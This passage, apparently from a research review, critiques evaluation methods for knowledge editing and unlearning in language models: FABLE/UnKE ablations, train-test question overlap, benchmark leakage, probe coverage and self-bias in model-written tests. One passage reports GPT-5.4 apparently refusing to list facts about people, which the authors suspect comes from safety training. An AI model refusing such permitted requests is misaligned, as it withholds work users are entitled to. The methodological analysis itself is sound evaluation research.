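| FABLE | yes | 97.78 | 53.31 |
| FABLE without its first stage | no | 94.92 | 7.56 |
| FABLE without its second stage | yes | 9.13 | 55.04 |

Training on the pairs raises UnKE's hit rate by 33.56 points, to slightly above FABLE's. This is the most informative comparison in the table because the editing method, model and passages stay the same. It suggests that the additional training questions, rather than the two-stage design, explain FABLE's lead over plain UnKE on single facts.

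Wang and colleagues describe the effect on UnKE's single-fact scores as a slight improvement. That would fit its 0.80-point lead over FABLE, but not its gain over plain UnKE.

Wang and colleagues mainly reply that FABLE remembers the passage better, with a ROUGE-L of 97.78 against 92.12 for UnKE with the pairs. Both methods had the same training material, so the 5.66-point advantage probably comes from FABLE's design. Adding the pairs to an existing method can also do harm, as it almost destroys AnyEdit's ability to reproduce the passage. However, Wang and colleagues used default settings for the other methods, and AnyEdit might do better with settings chosen for the new material.

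UnKE's passage recall fell by only 1.27 points when it received the pairs, although they say the pairs significantly impaired it. Most of FABLE's advantage was there before UnKE received any pairs. When Wang and colleagues doubled FABLE's training pairs, its passage score fell to 92.23, about the same as UnKE's with the original number, and its hit rate rose by only half a point.

Without the first stage, FABLE's result drops to 7.56. But FABLE also learns the answers to the short questions in that stage, so removing it removes both the design feature and the training on the question-answer pairs. The drop could be due to either or both.

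The drop may also come from the penalty in the second stage, which keeps the model's responses to the short questions close to what they were before that stage. This preserves correct answers after a successful first stage, but without a first stage it would preserve the unedited model's mostly wrong answers. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they removed the penalty for this test. If they kept it, that could explain why the hit rate is so close to the unedited model's 5.00 and so far below UnKE's 20.55, even though the second stage closely resembles UnKE.

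Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains come primarily from FABLE and not from the additional data. The evidence supports this for passage recall, but for single facts it mostly supports the opposite. All these tests used one model and one part of UnFine, so the results could differ with other models or data. FABLE's average lead of about 20 points in hit rate over AnyEdit in the main results is weak evidence for the two-stage design, because AnyEdit was not given the question-answer pairs in that comparison.

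Training on generated questions is still legitimate, since anybody who wants to update a model with a new text can have GPT-4o write questions about it first. UnFine provides good evidence that this whole procedure teaches a model more facts than training on the passage alone, provided that the test questions are new to the model.

### Whether the training and test questions overlap

Suppose an editing method trains on the pair "Where was Mira Kovan born?" and "Lund", and on no other pair. What a correct answer shows then depends on the test question:

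| Test question | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|
| Where was Mira Kovan born? | The model can repeat an answer it trained on |
| Which town does Mira Kovan come from? | It can retrieve the fact from a new wording |
| What did Mira Kovan train as? | It can retrieve a fact that no training question covered |

The published hit rates average over all three situations. Wang and colleagues also describe the training pairs ambiguously. In their introduction, they write that the pairs come "from our UnFine benchmark", which could mean that FABLE trains on the test questions, but an appendix describes a separate pipeline for producing the pairs. They report no check for overlap and mention no split between training and test questions in their README.

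The training and test questions almost certainly overlap in the facts they cover, because both come from the same passages and the training pipeline aims to cover each passage as fully as possible. It is less clear whether their wording overlaps. On UnFine-CF and UnFine-MQ, GPT-4o wrote both sets under similar rules, and there are few natural ways to ask where somebody was born, so some exact repeats seem likely. On UnFine-UnKE, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the test questions, which probably makes repeats rarer.

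The scores are weak evidence, but they make wholesale reuse of the test questions look unlikely. Partial overlap remains quite possible. Without its second stage, FABLE only learns the training pairs, and its hit rate on UnFine-UnKE is 55.04. That score would probably be much higher if the test questions were mostly copies of the training questions, although string matching rejects some correct answers and the edits may interfere with one another. FABLE's gains over the unedited Llama3-8B are also no larger where GPT-4o wrote both sets (46.40 points on UnFine-CF and 39.98 on UnFine-MQ) than on UnFine-UnKE (48.31), though the three parts differ in other ways.

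A researcher with both sets of questions could settle this fairly easily:

1. Convert all questions to lower case, remove the punctuation and count exact matches between the two sets for each passage.
2. Have a model decide which of the remaining test questions ask for the same fact as some training question, and check a sample of its decisions by hand.
3. Report the hit rate separately for repeated questions, reworded questions and facts without a training question.

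The last group may be very small if the training questions cover nearly everything. To enlarge it, the researcher can write training questions about half the sentences in each passage and test the model on the other half. This would show whether the edit teaches the model the passage or only the answers that GPT-4o extracted.

### Comparing methods that have the same training material

Wu and colleagues, who attributed poor single-fact recall to the training signal, also proposed a remedy called FOVEATED and tested it on UnFine with five editing methods. They say they left out FABLE because it adds question-answer pairs from an external model, while their comparisons always use the same training material, the general question and the passage.

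FOVEATED randomly changes the position information of the preceding text while the model learns each sentence, which makes the earlier sentences less reliable for predicting the next fact. For UnKE-style editing methods, it also uses FABLE's two-stage structure, but the first-stage targets are sentences from the passage instead of generated answers.

One of Wu and colleagues' tests therefore comes closest to testing FABLE's structure without its additional questions. They applied the two stages to μKE, a relative of UnKE, on Qwen2.5-7B and a subset of UnFine-UnKE. The two stages alone raised the hit rate from 15.7 to 17.9, and adding the random position changes raised it to 24.2. The implementation differs from FABLE's in several details, but the small gain from the two stages alone fits the view that FABLE's high hit rate comes mostly from the question-answer pairs.

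A high hit rate is also possible without the pairs. LoRA with FOVEATED, trained on only the passage and its general question, reached 56.8 on UnFine-UnKE with Llama-3.1-8B, up from 43.8 without FOVEATED. That is above FABLE's 53.31, but the two scores are only roughly comparable because the papers used different versions of Llama, and Wu and colleagues told the model to answer briefly.

Leaving FABLE out was reasonable because Wu and colleagues wanted to measure what FOVEATED adds to each method, but their comparison doesn't show which method works best in practice. A more useful comparison would run every method with and without the same set of pairs, as Wang and colleagues did for UnKE and AnyEdit, and report the time per edit. On Llama3-8B and UnFine-UnKE, FABLE takes about 357 seconds per edit and plain UnKE about 34.

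### Trained wordings in unlearning

The same mistake also inflates the scores of unlearning methods. If a method trains a model to stop answering certain questions and the test repeats those questions, a good score may show only that the model has learned not to answer them.

Yang and Yeung tested this with nine small models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They taught each model two sets of invented facts, one to forget later and one to keep, and trained a reference model on the same material without the facts to be forgotten. They then applied various unlearning methods, producing 820 candidate models across 45 runs. Researchers often judge such candidates by how closely they match the reference model on the wordings used in training, so Yang and Yeung compared this measure with results on new paraphrases.

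Many candidates that matched well on the trained wordings still held the facts. On the new paraphrases, their average loss was 2.82 nats below the level for facts that a model has never learned (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), which corresponds to giving the correct answer about 17 times as much probability. The problem was worst for methods that change the loss on particular texts, such as gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. The held-out test rejected 77–87% of their candidates. Methods that edit the weights more directly also removed the facts under new wordings, but they damaged the facts that the model was supposed to keep.

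For each forgotten fact, the held-out test takes the candidate's loss on paraphrases that no method trained on and subtracts the loss of the original model, which never learned the fact. It does the same for similar invented facts that none of the models learned. If the differences are significantly lower for the forgotten facts, the candidate retains some information about them.

Such a test needs enough facts to be able to reject anything. With *m* forgotten facts and *n* never-learned ones, the strongest possible result is that all the forgotten facts rank below all the others. The smallest p-value that an exact rank test can produce is therefore:

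> smallest p-value = 1 ÷ C(m + n, m)

Here C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *m* + *n*. With four facts of each kind, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. Yang and Yeung compared up to 20 candidates at a time, and their correction for multiple tests required a p-value of at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025, for the first rejection, so the test couldn't have rejected any candidate, no matter how much the candidate remembered. With 16 never-learned facts instead of four, the minimum falls to 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820. Adding never-learned facts takes little effort because they aren't used in training.

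Yang and Yeung also tried the test on models whose status they knew. It rejected the model that still had all the facts in 45 of 45 runs and accepted the reference model in 44. But the test is easy to fool on purpose. When they left a model's knowledge intact and only lowered the scores of the words in the answers, the test accepted it in 28 of 45 runs, so passing is much weaker evidence than failing.

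Dahal and colleagues' GONE makes a similar separation, using only the direct questions for unlearning and all the other types for testing. With Llama-3-8B, the popular method NPO scored 0.635 for effectiveness on the direct questions and 0.595 on paraphrases, where 1 would be complete success. This gap is much smaller than Yang and Yeung's results might suggest, although reverse questions exposed far more remaining knowledge. The gap may be smaller because GONE records whether the model still gives the correct answer, while Yang and Yeung measure the probability of that answer, which can stay high even after the model has started to answer differently.

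### Published test sets in later training data

Once a test set is public, companies that train language models may collect it with the rest of the web. Wang and colleagues link to an open copy of UnFine in their README, and they published the accompanying paper in a conference volume in July 2026. Namjoo and colleagues note that training on a benchmark can raise a model's score without improving its abilities, and that the people training the model may not notice.

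There is no direct evidence that this has happened with UnFine. Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both date from 2024, before UnFine existed, so their hit rates of 5.00 and 3.93 on UnFine-UnKE can serve as baselines for later models. If a new model scored 30 before any edit, its developers might well have trained it on the passages or the questions. This reasoning works best for counterfactual facts, which a model has little chance of learning elsewhere. A high score on UnFine-MQ could mean that the new model has learned more geography from other sources.

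A more reliable check is to invent new passages of the same kind and difficulty, have the same generator write questions about them with the same prompt, and test the unedited model on both the new and published questions. If the model does much better on the published ones, leakage is the most likely explanation. The builder can also give the model the first half of a published passage and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Doing so would be strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, but failure proves little, because a model can learn facts from a text that it can't recite.

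In editing research, this kind of leakage inflates the raw score but reduces the gain, because the model has less to learn. In unlearning research, if a new model's training data included TOFU from the web, a reference model built from that model will also have learned about the "forgotten" authors. An unlearned model could then match the reference without having forgotten them.

Faults in published questions can also pass into later benchmarks. HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA. Namjoo and colleagues' six features separated the answers in that portion almost as well (97.1%) as in the original HaluEval QA (97.3%). UnFine-UnKE similarly contains any faults in UnKEBench's pairs that Wang and colleagues didn't correct.

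Machine-written probes have the advantage of being easy to replace, since anyone with new passages and a generator can produce a new set with UnFine's prompt. A builder who expects a benchmark to last should probably keep part of it private from the start and compare scores on the public and private parts whenever a new model comes out.

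## Coverage: which facts and question forms the probes miss

A probe set can be accurate and free of leakage and still test only a small part of a text's content. *Coverage* means both the share of facts in the reference answer that the probes test and the share of ways to ask for those facts that they use. Low coverage is mainly a problem when the tested facts aren't typical of the rest, and they often aren't, because the rules for writing questions favour some kinds of fact over others.

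### Five probes for nine facts

The invented passage about Mira Kovan contains nine atomic facts, and the five example probes test five of them.

| Fact | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Mira Kovan was born in Lund | yes |
| She was born in 1961 | yes |
| She trained as a chemist | yes |
| She founded the Tarn Institute | no, two questions give it away |
| Elias founded it with her | no |
| Elias is her brother | no |
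| The founding was in 1994 | yes |
| She left the institute | no, a question gives it away |
| The reason was a dispute over funding | yes |

Coverage is therefore 5/9, or 56%. Two of the missing facts are in the questions themselves. "In what year did Mira Kovan found the Tarn Institute?" already contains the fact that she founded it, so the answer "1994" doesn't show that the model could supply that fact. The other two concern Elias.

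The coverage figure depends on how finely one splits the text into facts. Counting "with her brother Elias" as a single fact gives 5/8, or 63%. Coverage figures are comparable only if they are based on the same list of facts.

Part of the gap is simple arithmetic, because five single-fact probes can't cover more than five facts. For a passage with *n* facts, where *n* is at least five:

> highest possible coverage = 5 ÷ n

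With five questions per passage, each testing one fact, coverage of a passage with 20 facts can't exceed 25%. If another passage has only five facts, average coverage across the two can reach 62.5%, although the probes test only ten of the 25 facts. Asking the generator for one question per fact would remove this limit. Long passages would then have more questions and so more weight in the overall score, but a builder can correct for that by averaging within each passage first.

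The rule that answers should be short entities puts names, places and dates in the answers and leaves the relations between them in the questions. If a model had learned that Mira Kovan took over an existing institute in 1994 rather than founding one, none of the five probes would reveal the error. "Did Mira Kovan found the Tarn Institute or take it over?" would reveal it, but that is close to the yes/no questions that UnFine's prompt discourages. An open question about her role might have the answer "founder", which string matching could reject because the passage only has "founded".

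The 15-token limit also makes it hard to test explanations with several steps. "A dispute over funding" fits, but suppose the passage said that the board accepted money from a chemical company, that Mira Kovan objected because the company wanted to approve publications, and that she resigned after losing a vote. The generator would have to pick one step or leave out the whole explanation. A high hit rate on UnFine is therefore weak evidence that an edited model can explain anything.

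The ban on "Who" and "Whose" makes questions about people less likely without excluding them. "With whom did Mira Kovan found the Tarn Institute?" is still allowed, but a generator may be more likely to ask about a date. It may also break the ban, as Wang and colleagues do in one of their example questions. In a biography, the ban also discourages most questions whose answer is the subject, and none of the five probes has Mira Kovan as its answer. This matters for unlearning, because reverse questions, which give a detail and ask for the subject, exposed much more remaining knowledge on the GONE benchmark.

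Wu and colleagues print five UnFine probes in their main case studies. The expected answers are 1842, 25, South Yorkshire, "over 50 people" and 1903, so four are numbers, one is a place and none names a person. These probes are not a random sample, and two come from UnFine-UnKE, whose questions GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote under slightly different rules. But a user of the benchmark could easily check the whole set by comparing the share of people among the expected answers with their share among the entities in the passages.

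Four more probes would cover the rest of the Mira Kovan passage:

| Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Which institute did Mira Kovan found? | the Tarn Institute |
| With whom did Mira Kovan found the Tarn Institute? | Elias |
| How is Elias, who co-founded the Tarn Institute, related to Mira Kovan? | brother |
| What did Mira Kovan do after a dispute over funding at the Tarn Institute? | left it |

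Several of these reveal the answers to other probes, so better coverage makes separate conversations even more important.

### Facts near the end of a passage

A fact's position in the passage matters as well as its type. Wu and colleagues found that edited models do worse on later questions, so a probe set drawn mostly from the start of a passage will give scores that are too high.

In their LoRA result, coverage of the expected words fell from 59.3% at the first question to 24.2% at the seventh. If it fell by the same amount at each step, the average over all seven questions would be about 42%, but the average over only the first three would be about 53% for the same model.

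The real effect of position could be smaller. Only passages with seven questions contribute to the figure for the seventh question, and those passages may be longer or harder than the rest. The generator might also write its easiest questions first. A builder could check for this by asking the questions with the passage in the prompt, where a fact's position should matter much less.

Leaving out late questions may distort comparisons between methods less than it distorts the scores themselves. FOVEATED, Wu and colleagues' proposed remedy, raised recall by about 6.0 points on average from the fifth question onwards, similar to its gain on the second to fourth questions. A set without late questions would have estimated the improvement fairly well but overstated how much of each passage the model had learned.

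A builder can find such gaps by recording which sentence each probe tests and reporting coverage for each sentence, or for each third of a longer passage. The probes about Mira Kovan test both facts in the first sentence but only three of the seven in the second.

### Measuring coverage

To measure coverage, someone has to list the facts without looking at the questions, then check which facts the questions cover. If the generator lists the facts before writing its questions, any fact it misses will be absent from both the list and the questions, and coverage will look complete.

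*Confess What You Know* has a good protocol for the matching step, although the paper applies it to training questions. When nobody has access to the original training data, a model has to generate the questions about the facts to be forgotten. To compare ways of generating them, the researchers checked how many known facts about 20 of TOFU's invented authors each one recovered:

1. They took the 400 original question-answer pairs about these authors as the complete list of facts.
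2. An embedding model converted every pair, original or generated, into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings.
3. For each original pair, a program retrieved the three most similar generated pairs about the same author.
4. GPT-4o decided whether any of the three expressed the same fact. The attribute and its value both had to agree, so "lives in Tehran" doesn't match "was born in Tehran". Differences in wording were acceptable.

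They then repeated the matching in the other direction. This gives two measures:

> recall = listed facts that some question matches ÷ all listed facts
>
> precision = questions that match some listed fact ÷ all questions

Recall measures coverage, and precision measures the share of questions that concern facts on the list. When the judge matched the original pairs against themselves, both were 0.983 instead of 1, so it makes few mistakes in matching identical pairs.

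CONFS is the paper's own triple-based method. Its "reconfession" step prompts the model for further details about the triples, and a filter then removes answers the model doesn't give consistently.

| How the questions were generated | Questions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model freely recalls question-answer pairs | 392 | 0.177 | 0.094 |
| The procedure of RWKU, an unlearning benchmark | 4,000 | 0.158 | 0.258 |
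| CONFS, without reconfession or filter | 634 | 0.345 | 0.178 |
| CONFS, with reconfession | 757 | 0.375 | 0.227 |
| CONFS, with reconfession and filter | 300 | 0.378 | 0.430 |

The largest set has the lowest recall. Its 4,000 questions recover about 63 of the 400 facts. About 1,030 of the questions match some fact, or roughly 16 for every fact recovered. The printed examples suggest a reason, since many ask for a discussion of an author's writing style or literary influences instead of a specific detail. The number of questions is therefore a very poor measure of coverage.

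In the last two rows, recall rose from 0.375 to 0.378 even though the filter removed more than half of the questions, which couldn't happen if the matching were perfect. Only three questions are retrieved at a time, so removing some may have let correct matches reach the judge that were previously left out. The difference is about one fact in 400 and hardly matters here, but it is a reason to retrieve more than three candidates when a set contains many near-duplicates.

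A bigger problem is that some of TOFU's answers combine several facts, such as an author's full name and place of birth. CONFS splits these facts across several questions, and the protocol gives no credit when the questions cover the combined answer only together. The paper reports that in more than half of the misses, the generated set contained at least one component of the answer. The printed examples only partly support this. One counts "In which city is Rajeev Majumdar located?" as containing a component of his birthplace, although people often don't live where they were born. Splitting the listed facts before matching would settle most such cases.

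The same protocol works for a probe set, with two changes. A passage with five or ten probes doesn't need the retrieval step, because the judge can read them all. The judge should also credit a probe only for facts in its *answer*. With this rule, the five probes for the Mira Kovan passage have a recall of 5/9, or 0.56, and a precision of 1. If the judge also credited facts in the questions, it would count the founding of the Tarn Institute and Kovan's departure as covered, and recall would rise to 7/9.

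UnFine supplies questions, answers and key phrases but no list of facts, so measuring its coverage requires making one. A few hundred passages would be enough for a useful estimate. The list of missed facts is more informative than the percentage, because it shows whether the misses are random or mainly involve people, reasons and sentences late in the passage.

### A knowledge-graph audit of MUSE

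The most thorough coverage check examines MUSE, the unlearning benchmark that scores recitation and question answering separately. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out that MUSE has only 100 questions for a very large body of text, and they built a system called LUCID to test far more of that text. They described an earlier version, called HANKER, in *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal* (2025).

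LUCID starts with the texts that a model should forget and the texts it should keep. A small extraction model, REBEL-large, converts each set into triples, which form a knowledge graph with entities as points and facts as connections. LUCID removes every triple that appears in both graphs, since the model is allowed to keep those facts. DeepSeek-V3 then receives each remaining triple with its source passage and writes about four questions per fact on average.

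For MUSE's news articles, this produced 69,609 questions about 16,912 facts. For its other collection, the Harry Potter books, it produced 111,855 questions about 27,254 facts. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues also used the graphs to estimate MUSE's own coverage, counting a fact as covered if both of its entities matched those in a MUSE question:

| Collection | Facts extracted | Covered by MUSE | Coverage | Covered after removing shared facts |
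|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 24,763 | 193 | 0.78% | 102 of 16,912 (0.60%) |
| Books | 41,123 | 2,922 | 7.11% | 473 of 27,254 (1.74%) |

This method can overstate coverage, because a question can mention two entities without testing the relation between them. It can also understate coverage, because many of the extracted triples are wrong. In a manual check of 100 text passages from each collection, only 76% of the news triples and 61% of the book triples were accurate. If all the false triples were among the uncovered ones, MUSE's true coverage would still be very low, at about 1.0% for news and 11.6% for books.

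However, a benchmark can be good despite low coverage, just as an opinion poll of a tiny share of the population can be accurate if the sample is random. MUSE's questions weren't a random sample of the facts. As a result, about 84% of the facts that the Books questions touched also appeared in the texts that the model should keep (last column of the table). Correct answers to questions about those facts may not be a sign that unlearning failed.

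The next table compares the two question sets on models before and after unlearning. It gives the number of questions for which the output contained every word of the expected answer. The last method, task vectors, subtracts the weight changes that training on the unwanted text produces from the model. The other three methods protect the remaining knowledge, either by training further on text to be kept or by penalizing changes in the model's output on that text.

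| Model | News, MUSE | News, LUCID | Books, MUSE | Books, LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33 | 4,688 | 25 | 4,729 |
| Gradient ascent with output penalty | 18 | 3,702 | 6 | 3,490 |
| NPO with further training | 27 | 4,454 | 0 | 1,435 |
| NPO with output penalty | 19 | 3,780 | 4 | 3,447 |
| Task vectors | 33 | 4,853 | 25 | 4,700 |

Jiang, Zhai and colleagues describe the rise from 33 to 4,688 as a 142-fold increase in detection power. This is misleading because LUCID asks almost 700 times as many news questions. As a share of questions asked, the count falls from 33% to 6.7%. The counts are also of questions, so a single fact can be counted several times.

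The change after unlearning is much better evidence. For the books, NPO with further training reduced MUSE's count from 25 to zero, but LUCID's count fell by only 70%, leaving 1,435 questions that the model still answered. For the news, gradient ascent reduced the count by 45% on MUSE's questions and 21% on LUCID's. The gap was wider when a small language model judged whether the output had the same meaning as the expected answer, with falls of 84% on MUSE and 8% on LUCID.

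More systematic questions therefore changed the conclusion about how much the models had forgotten. On the word-matching measure, both question sets ranked the four methods in the same order on both collections. But the rankings differed on the meaning-based measure, where NPO with further training had the most remaining answers on MUSE's Books questions and the fewest on LUCID's.

There are two reasons to treat LUCID's absolute numbers with care. The expected answers were consistent with the source for 91% of the news questions and 84% of the book questions, so the rest are faulty. The main comparison also lacks a model that never trained on the texts, and such a model might guess some of the answers that do match the source.

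With the shared facts left in, the news set has 126,224 questions, and the model edited with task vectors answers 18,166 of them correctly by the word-matching measure. With those facts removed, it answers 4,853 of 69,609 correctly. It got about 24% of the removed questions right and 7% of the others, so including the shared facts makes unlearning look worse than it is. The paper states in one place that including them overestimates the effectiveness of unlearning, but a higher score on these questions means less forgetting. LUCID only removes exact matches between triples, so it probably leaves some shared facts in the test.

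### Indirect questions and other names

A probe set can cover every fact and still miss most of the ways to ask about each one. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for unlearning, using questions that reach the same answer through one, two or three facts. The direct question "Name the author of the book 'The Shining'" has the answer Stephen King. "Name the author of the book whose protagonist was named Jack Torrance" has the same answer, but the model must identify the book first.

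They generated the questions from the model's own answers. Before unlearning, they prompted the model about a person, converted the reply into triples for a graph, then prompted it about the entities in those triples, and so on. To limit the graph's size, they followed fewer new entities at each step. With each step 80% as large as the last, the graph had an average of about 58 entities after one step and 141 after three. Building it took between 228 and 1,942 model calls per person. They also used the model to identify which names referred to the same entity and which facts unlearning the person should remove.

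Shah and colleagues then drew 100 questions of each type at random and tested 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with people from the RWKU benchmark as the unlearning targets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including for the methods with the lowest and highest averages.

| Facts needed | Before unlearning | Average of 12 methods | ULD (lowest) | Task vectors (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
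| One | 98.6 | 20.1 | 11.2 | 28.3 |
| Two | 97.2 | 27.0 | 18.7 | 44.5 |
| Three | 84.1 | 33.9 | 28.1 | 54.1 |

The original model scored lowest on the three-fact questions, but after unlearning with any of the 12 methods, scores were highest on those questions. The unlearned models kept about 20% of the original model's accuracy on direct questions and about 40% on three-fact questions. By this measure, a test with only direct questions would have missed half of the remaining knowledge.

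Aliases had a smaller effect. When Shah and colleagues replaced the intermediate entity in a two-fact question with an alias, average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.4%, with increases for all 12 methods. Prompting the model to solve the question step by step made almost no difference (26.9%).

Their explanation is that unlearning mainly disrupts the usual route to an answer. They decoded the model's internal states and found that, for direct questions, it mostly identified the answer in its middle layers. For two-fact questions, it identified the first entity in layers 1–11 and the final answer in layers 12–32. A method that damages the middle layers could therefore block the direct route and leave the indirect one partly intact. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of where the model processes the two kinds of question, and it doesn't prove that the difference in layers causes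 the difference in accuracy.

The comparison is also weak because the questions of each type were separate random samples, so they may have ended in different facts, and some facts are easier to forget than others. A builder can avoid this by writing a direct and an indirect question for the same final fact and comparing them in pairs. The original model also scored only 84.1% on three-fact questions, which is odd because Shah and colleagues say they used only questions that it could answer.

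Here too, the new questions changed the estimate of how much knowledge remained more than they changed the ranking of the methods. The methods' forgetting scores on the new questions had a rank correlation of 0.87 with those from RWKU's existing test. A modest set of direct questions is probably enough for a developer choosing the best of several unlearning methods, but it isn't enough to show that a person's private details are gone.

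Asking the model what it knows also misses some questions. The generated questions matched about 78% of RWKU's existing questions and 66% of TOFU's. Shah and colleagues also warn that models often give inconsistent accounts of obscure or highly technical subjects. If a reference text exists, a builder should use it as well as the model's own account.

### Asking without a list of questions

Giordano and Razniewski (2026) argue in *Beyond Questions* that writing better lists can't solve the problem, because any fixed set of questions measures only the knowledge its designers thought to ask about. They call this availability bias. A model may know a great deal that no question covers, and a high score doesn't show that its knowledge is broad.

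Their alternative, BeQu, asks the model to list every fact it can about an entity, as triples. The full benchmark has 10,000 entities, each with reference facts taken from Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents. A second model judges what share of the tested model's statements the references support (precision) and what share of the reference facts the statements cover (recall). To limit the cost, Giordano and Razniewski compared 20 models on 500 of the entities.

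Of the 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, at 34.9%, with 39.3% precision. GPT-5.4 had the best balance of the two, with 26.4% recall and 67.1% precision. The method can also expose false beliefs that nobody would have thought to ask about. When the researchers asked about 100 things that don't exist, GPT-5.4 made statements about 22 of them and Llama 4 Scout made statements about 91.

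The drawback is that BeQu can't distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it leaves out. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that these were deliberate refusals to discuss people, perhaps because of safety training. When they raised Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high, its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%. Its parameters were the same in both tests, but it returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities at low effort, compared with 15 at high effort. Recall on BeQu therefore depends on both which facts are stored in a model and how many of them it writes out.

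The prompt matters for the same reason. When GPT-5.4 had to choose relations from a fixed list based on the web standard Schema.org, its precision rose to 77.3%, but its recall was only 11.7%.

BeQu also needs a list, because its recall depends on the reference documents. In a check on 100 entities, 20 documents contained only 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of that in 200. Adding documents would change every model's recall. The judge is also imperfect, and agreed with people on 83% of the statements they checked.

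The argument about availability bias is strongest for general knowledge, where nobody can list everything a model might know. It is weaker for model editing, where the reference answer is a short passage and a careful reader can list nearly all of its facts. There are still unlimited ways to ask about those facts.

An open prompt would also be a poor replacement for probes when testing edited models. "Tell me everything you know about Kathy Saltzman" is very close to the general question that UnKE trains on, so the edited model could recite the passage. Its recall would look almost perfect, and the test would miss the failure that UnFine was built to find.

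Open prompts are more useful in unlearning, where they can find facts that the list lacks. A builder can ask the original model several times, at different levels of reasoning effort, for everything it knows about a person, and add any new facts to the list drawn from the reference text. The builder can then test the unlearned model with direct, reverse and indirect probes for each fact. Running the open prompt on the unlearned model as well takes little extra effort. If the response includes a fact the model was meant to forget, unlearning has failed for that fact, and no further probe is needed to show it.

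## Bias from the model that wrote the probes

A model can score too high on a test because it wrote the test, an effect called *self-bias*. If GPT-4o writes the probes and is also one of the tested models, the wording may resemble its own output, or the probes may cover facts it already gets right. This mainly distorts comparisons between models. A generator can also write easier questions than a person would, which raises the scores of all the tested models and mainly distorts the scores themselves.

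### A formula for self-bias

A high score on a model's own test isn't proof of self-bias, because the test may simply be easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

> relative score = model's score ÷ average score of the reference models
>
> self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

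Suppose a model scores 66% on a test it wrote, and the reference models average 60%. Its relative score is 1.10. On a human-written test of the same ability, the model scores 50% and the reference models also average 50%, so its relative score is 1.00. Its self-bias is the difference between the two relative scores, 0.10.

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write multiple-choice questions in mathematics and general language understanding. The human-written tests were MATH and MMLU-Pro. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, these values correspond to about 6 and 3.5 percentage points, respectively.

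The formula assumes that no model has trained on the human-written test. If a model has trained on MATH, its relative score on MATH is too high and its self-bias looks too small. Yuan and colleagues found statistical signs of such training for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Their method flags models that do better on the human-written test than their results on generated tests would predict, so it might also flag a model that is better at human-written questions for some other reason. A builder can avoid the problem by comparing a model's relative score on its own test with its relative scores on tests by other generators, which doesn't require a human-written test.

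### Three sources of self-bias

Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from its own language style, its choice of question domain, and its own wrong answers in the answer key. To isolate each source, they changed one part of a human-written test at a time and subtracted the model's relative score on the original test from its relative score on the changed one.

| Source | Questions | Answer key | Mathematics | Language understanding |
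|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language style | Human-written, reworded by the model | Human | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Question domain | The model's own, reworded by an annotator | Annotator | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | Human-written | The model's own | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Self-bias as a whole | The model's own | The model's own | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Wrong labels are the most important source of this bias. If the model that writes the probes calculates 17 × 6 as 112, it will put 112 in the answer key and probably give the same answer when tested. The scorer then marks that model correct and marks every model that answers 102 incorrect.

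Yuan and colleagues also prove that this advantage can't be negative on average. Suppose model *i* gives answer *y* to a question with probability *p*ᵢ(*y*), and there are *T* models. The average chance that a model agrees with its own label, minus the average chance that it agrees with a label from a randomly chosen member of the group, is:

> 1 ÷ (2T²) × the sum of (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))² over all pairs of models i, j and all answers y

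A sum of squares is never negative, and this one grows as the models disagree more. The result holds for the group as a whole but not for each member, because a hesitant model can agree more often with a confident model's labels than with its own.

The three estimates for mathematics add up to 0.137, a third more than the self-bias they are supposed to explain, so they must overlap. OpenAI's o3-mini did the annotation for the question-domain test, and it may share some habits with the two OpenAI models among the seven. These problems make the smaller estimates uncertain, but the estimate for wrong labels is so much larger than the others that they still seem to be the main source of the bias.

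### Combining several generators

Silencer, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, uses several generators to cancel out one another's biases. It changes the individual questions in three ways:

- Each generator lists topics and other attributes for the questions, then sees all the lists and merges the best entries into its own. This reduces the bias from question domain.
- A randomly chosen generator rewords each question, so that no test has a single style.
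- Each generator sees the other models' answers and reasoning before it settles on the final label.

Silencer then combines the tests into one mixed test of the same size, starting with an equal share from each. It computes every model's score on the mixture and gives a larger share to the tests whose scores correlate well with the mixture's scores. It repeats this until the shares stop changing. The mixture takes the place of a human-written test.

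Yuan and colleagues judged the result by correlating a group of models' scores on the generated test with their scores on a human-written one. Over three tasks and two ways of generating questions, the average correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. For one of the generation methods, they also report results at the intermediate stages, and the table averages these over the three tasks.

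| Stage | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.104 | 0.705 |
| After changes to the individual questions | 0.082 | 0.738 |
| After mixing the tests in equal shares | 0.016 | 0.833 |
| After adjusting the shares | 0.007 | 0.863 |

Mixing questions from the generators in equal shares accounts for about 60% of the gain in correlation and is the easiest part of the method to copy. Self-bias falls partly because a model that wrote only a quarter of the questions can benefit from only a quarter of its own mistakes. Adjusting the shares raises the correlation from 0.937 to 0.955 with seven generators but only from 0.909 to 0.912 with three, so someone with two or three generators can skip that step.

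### When the same model also grades

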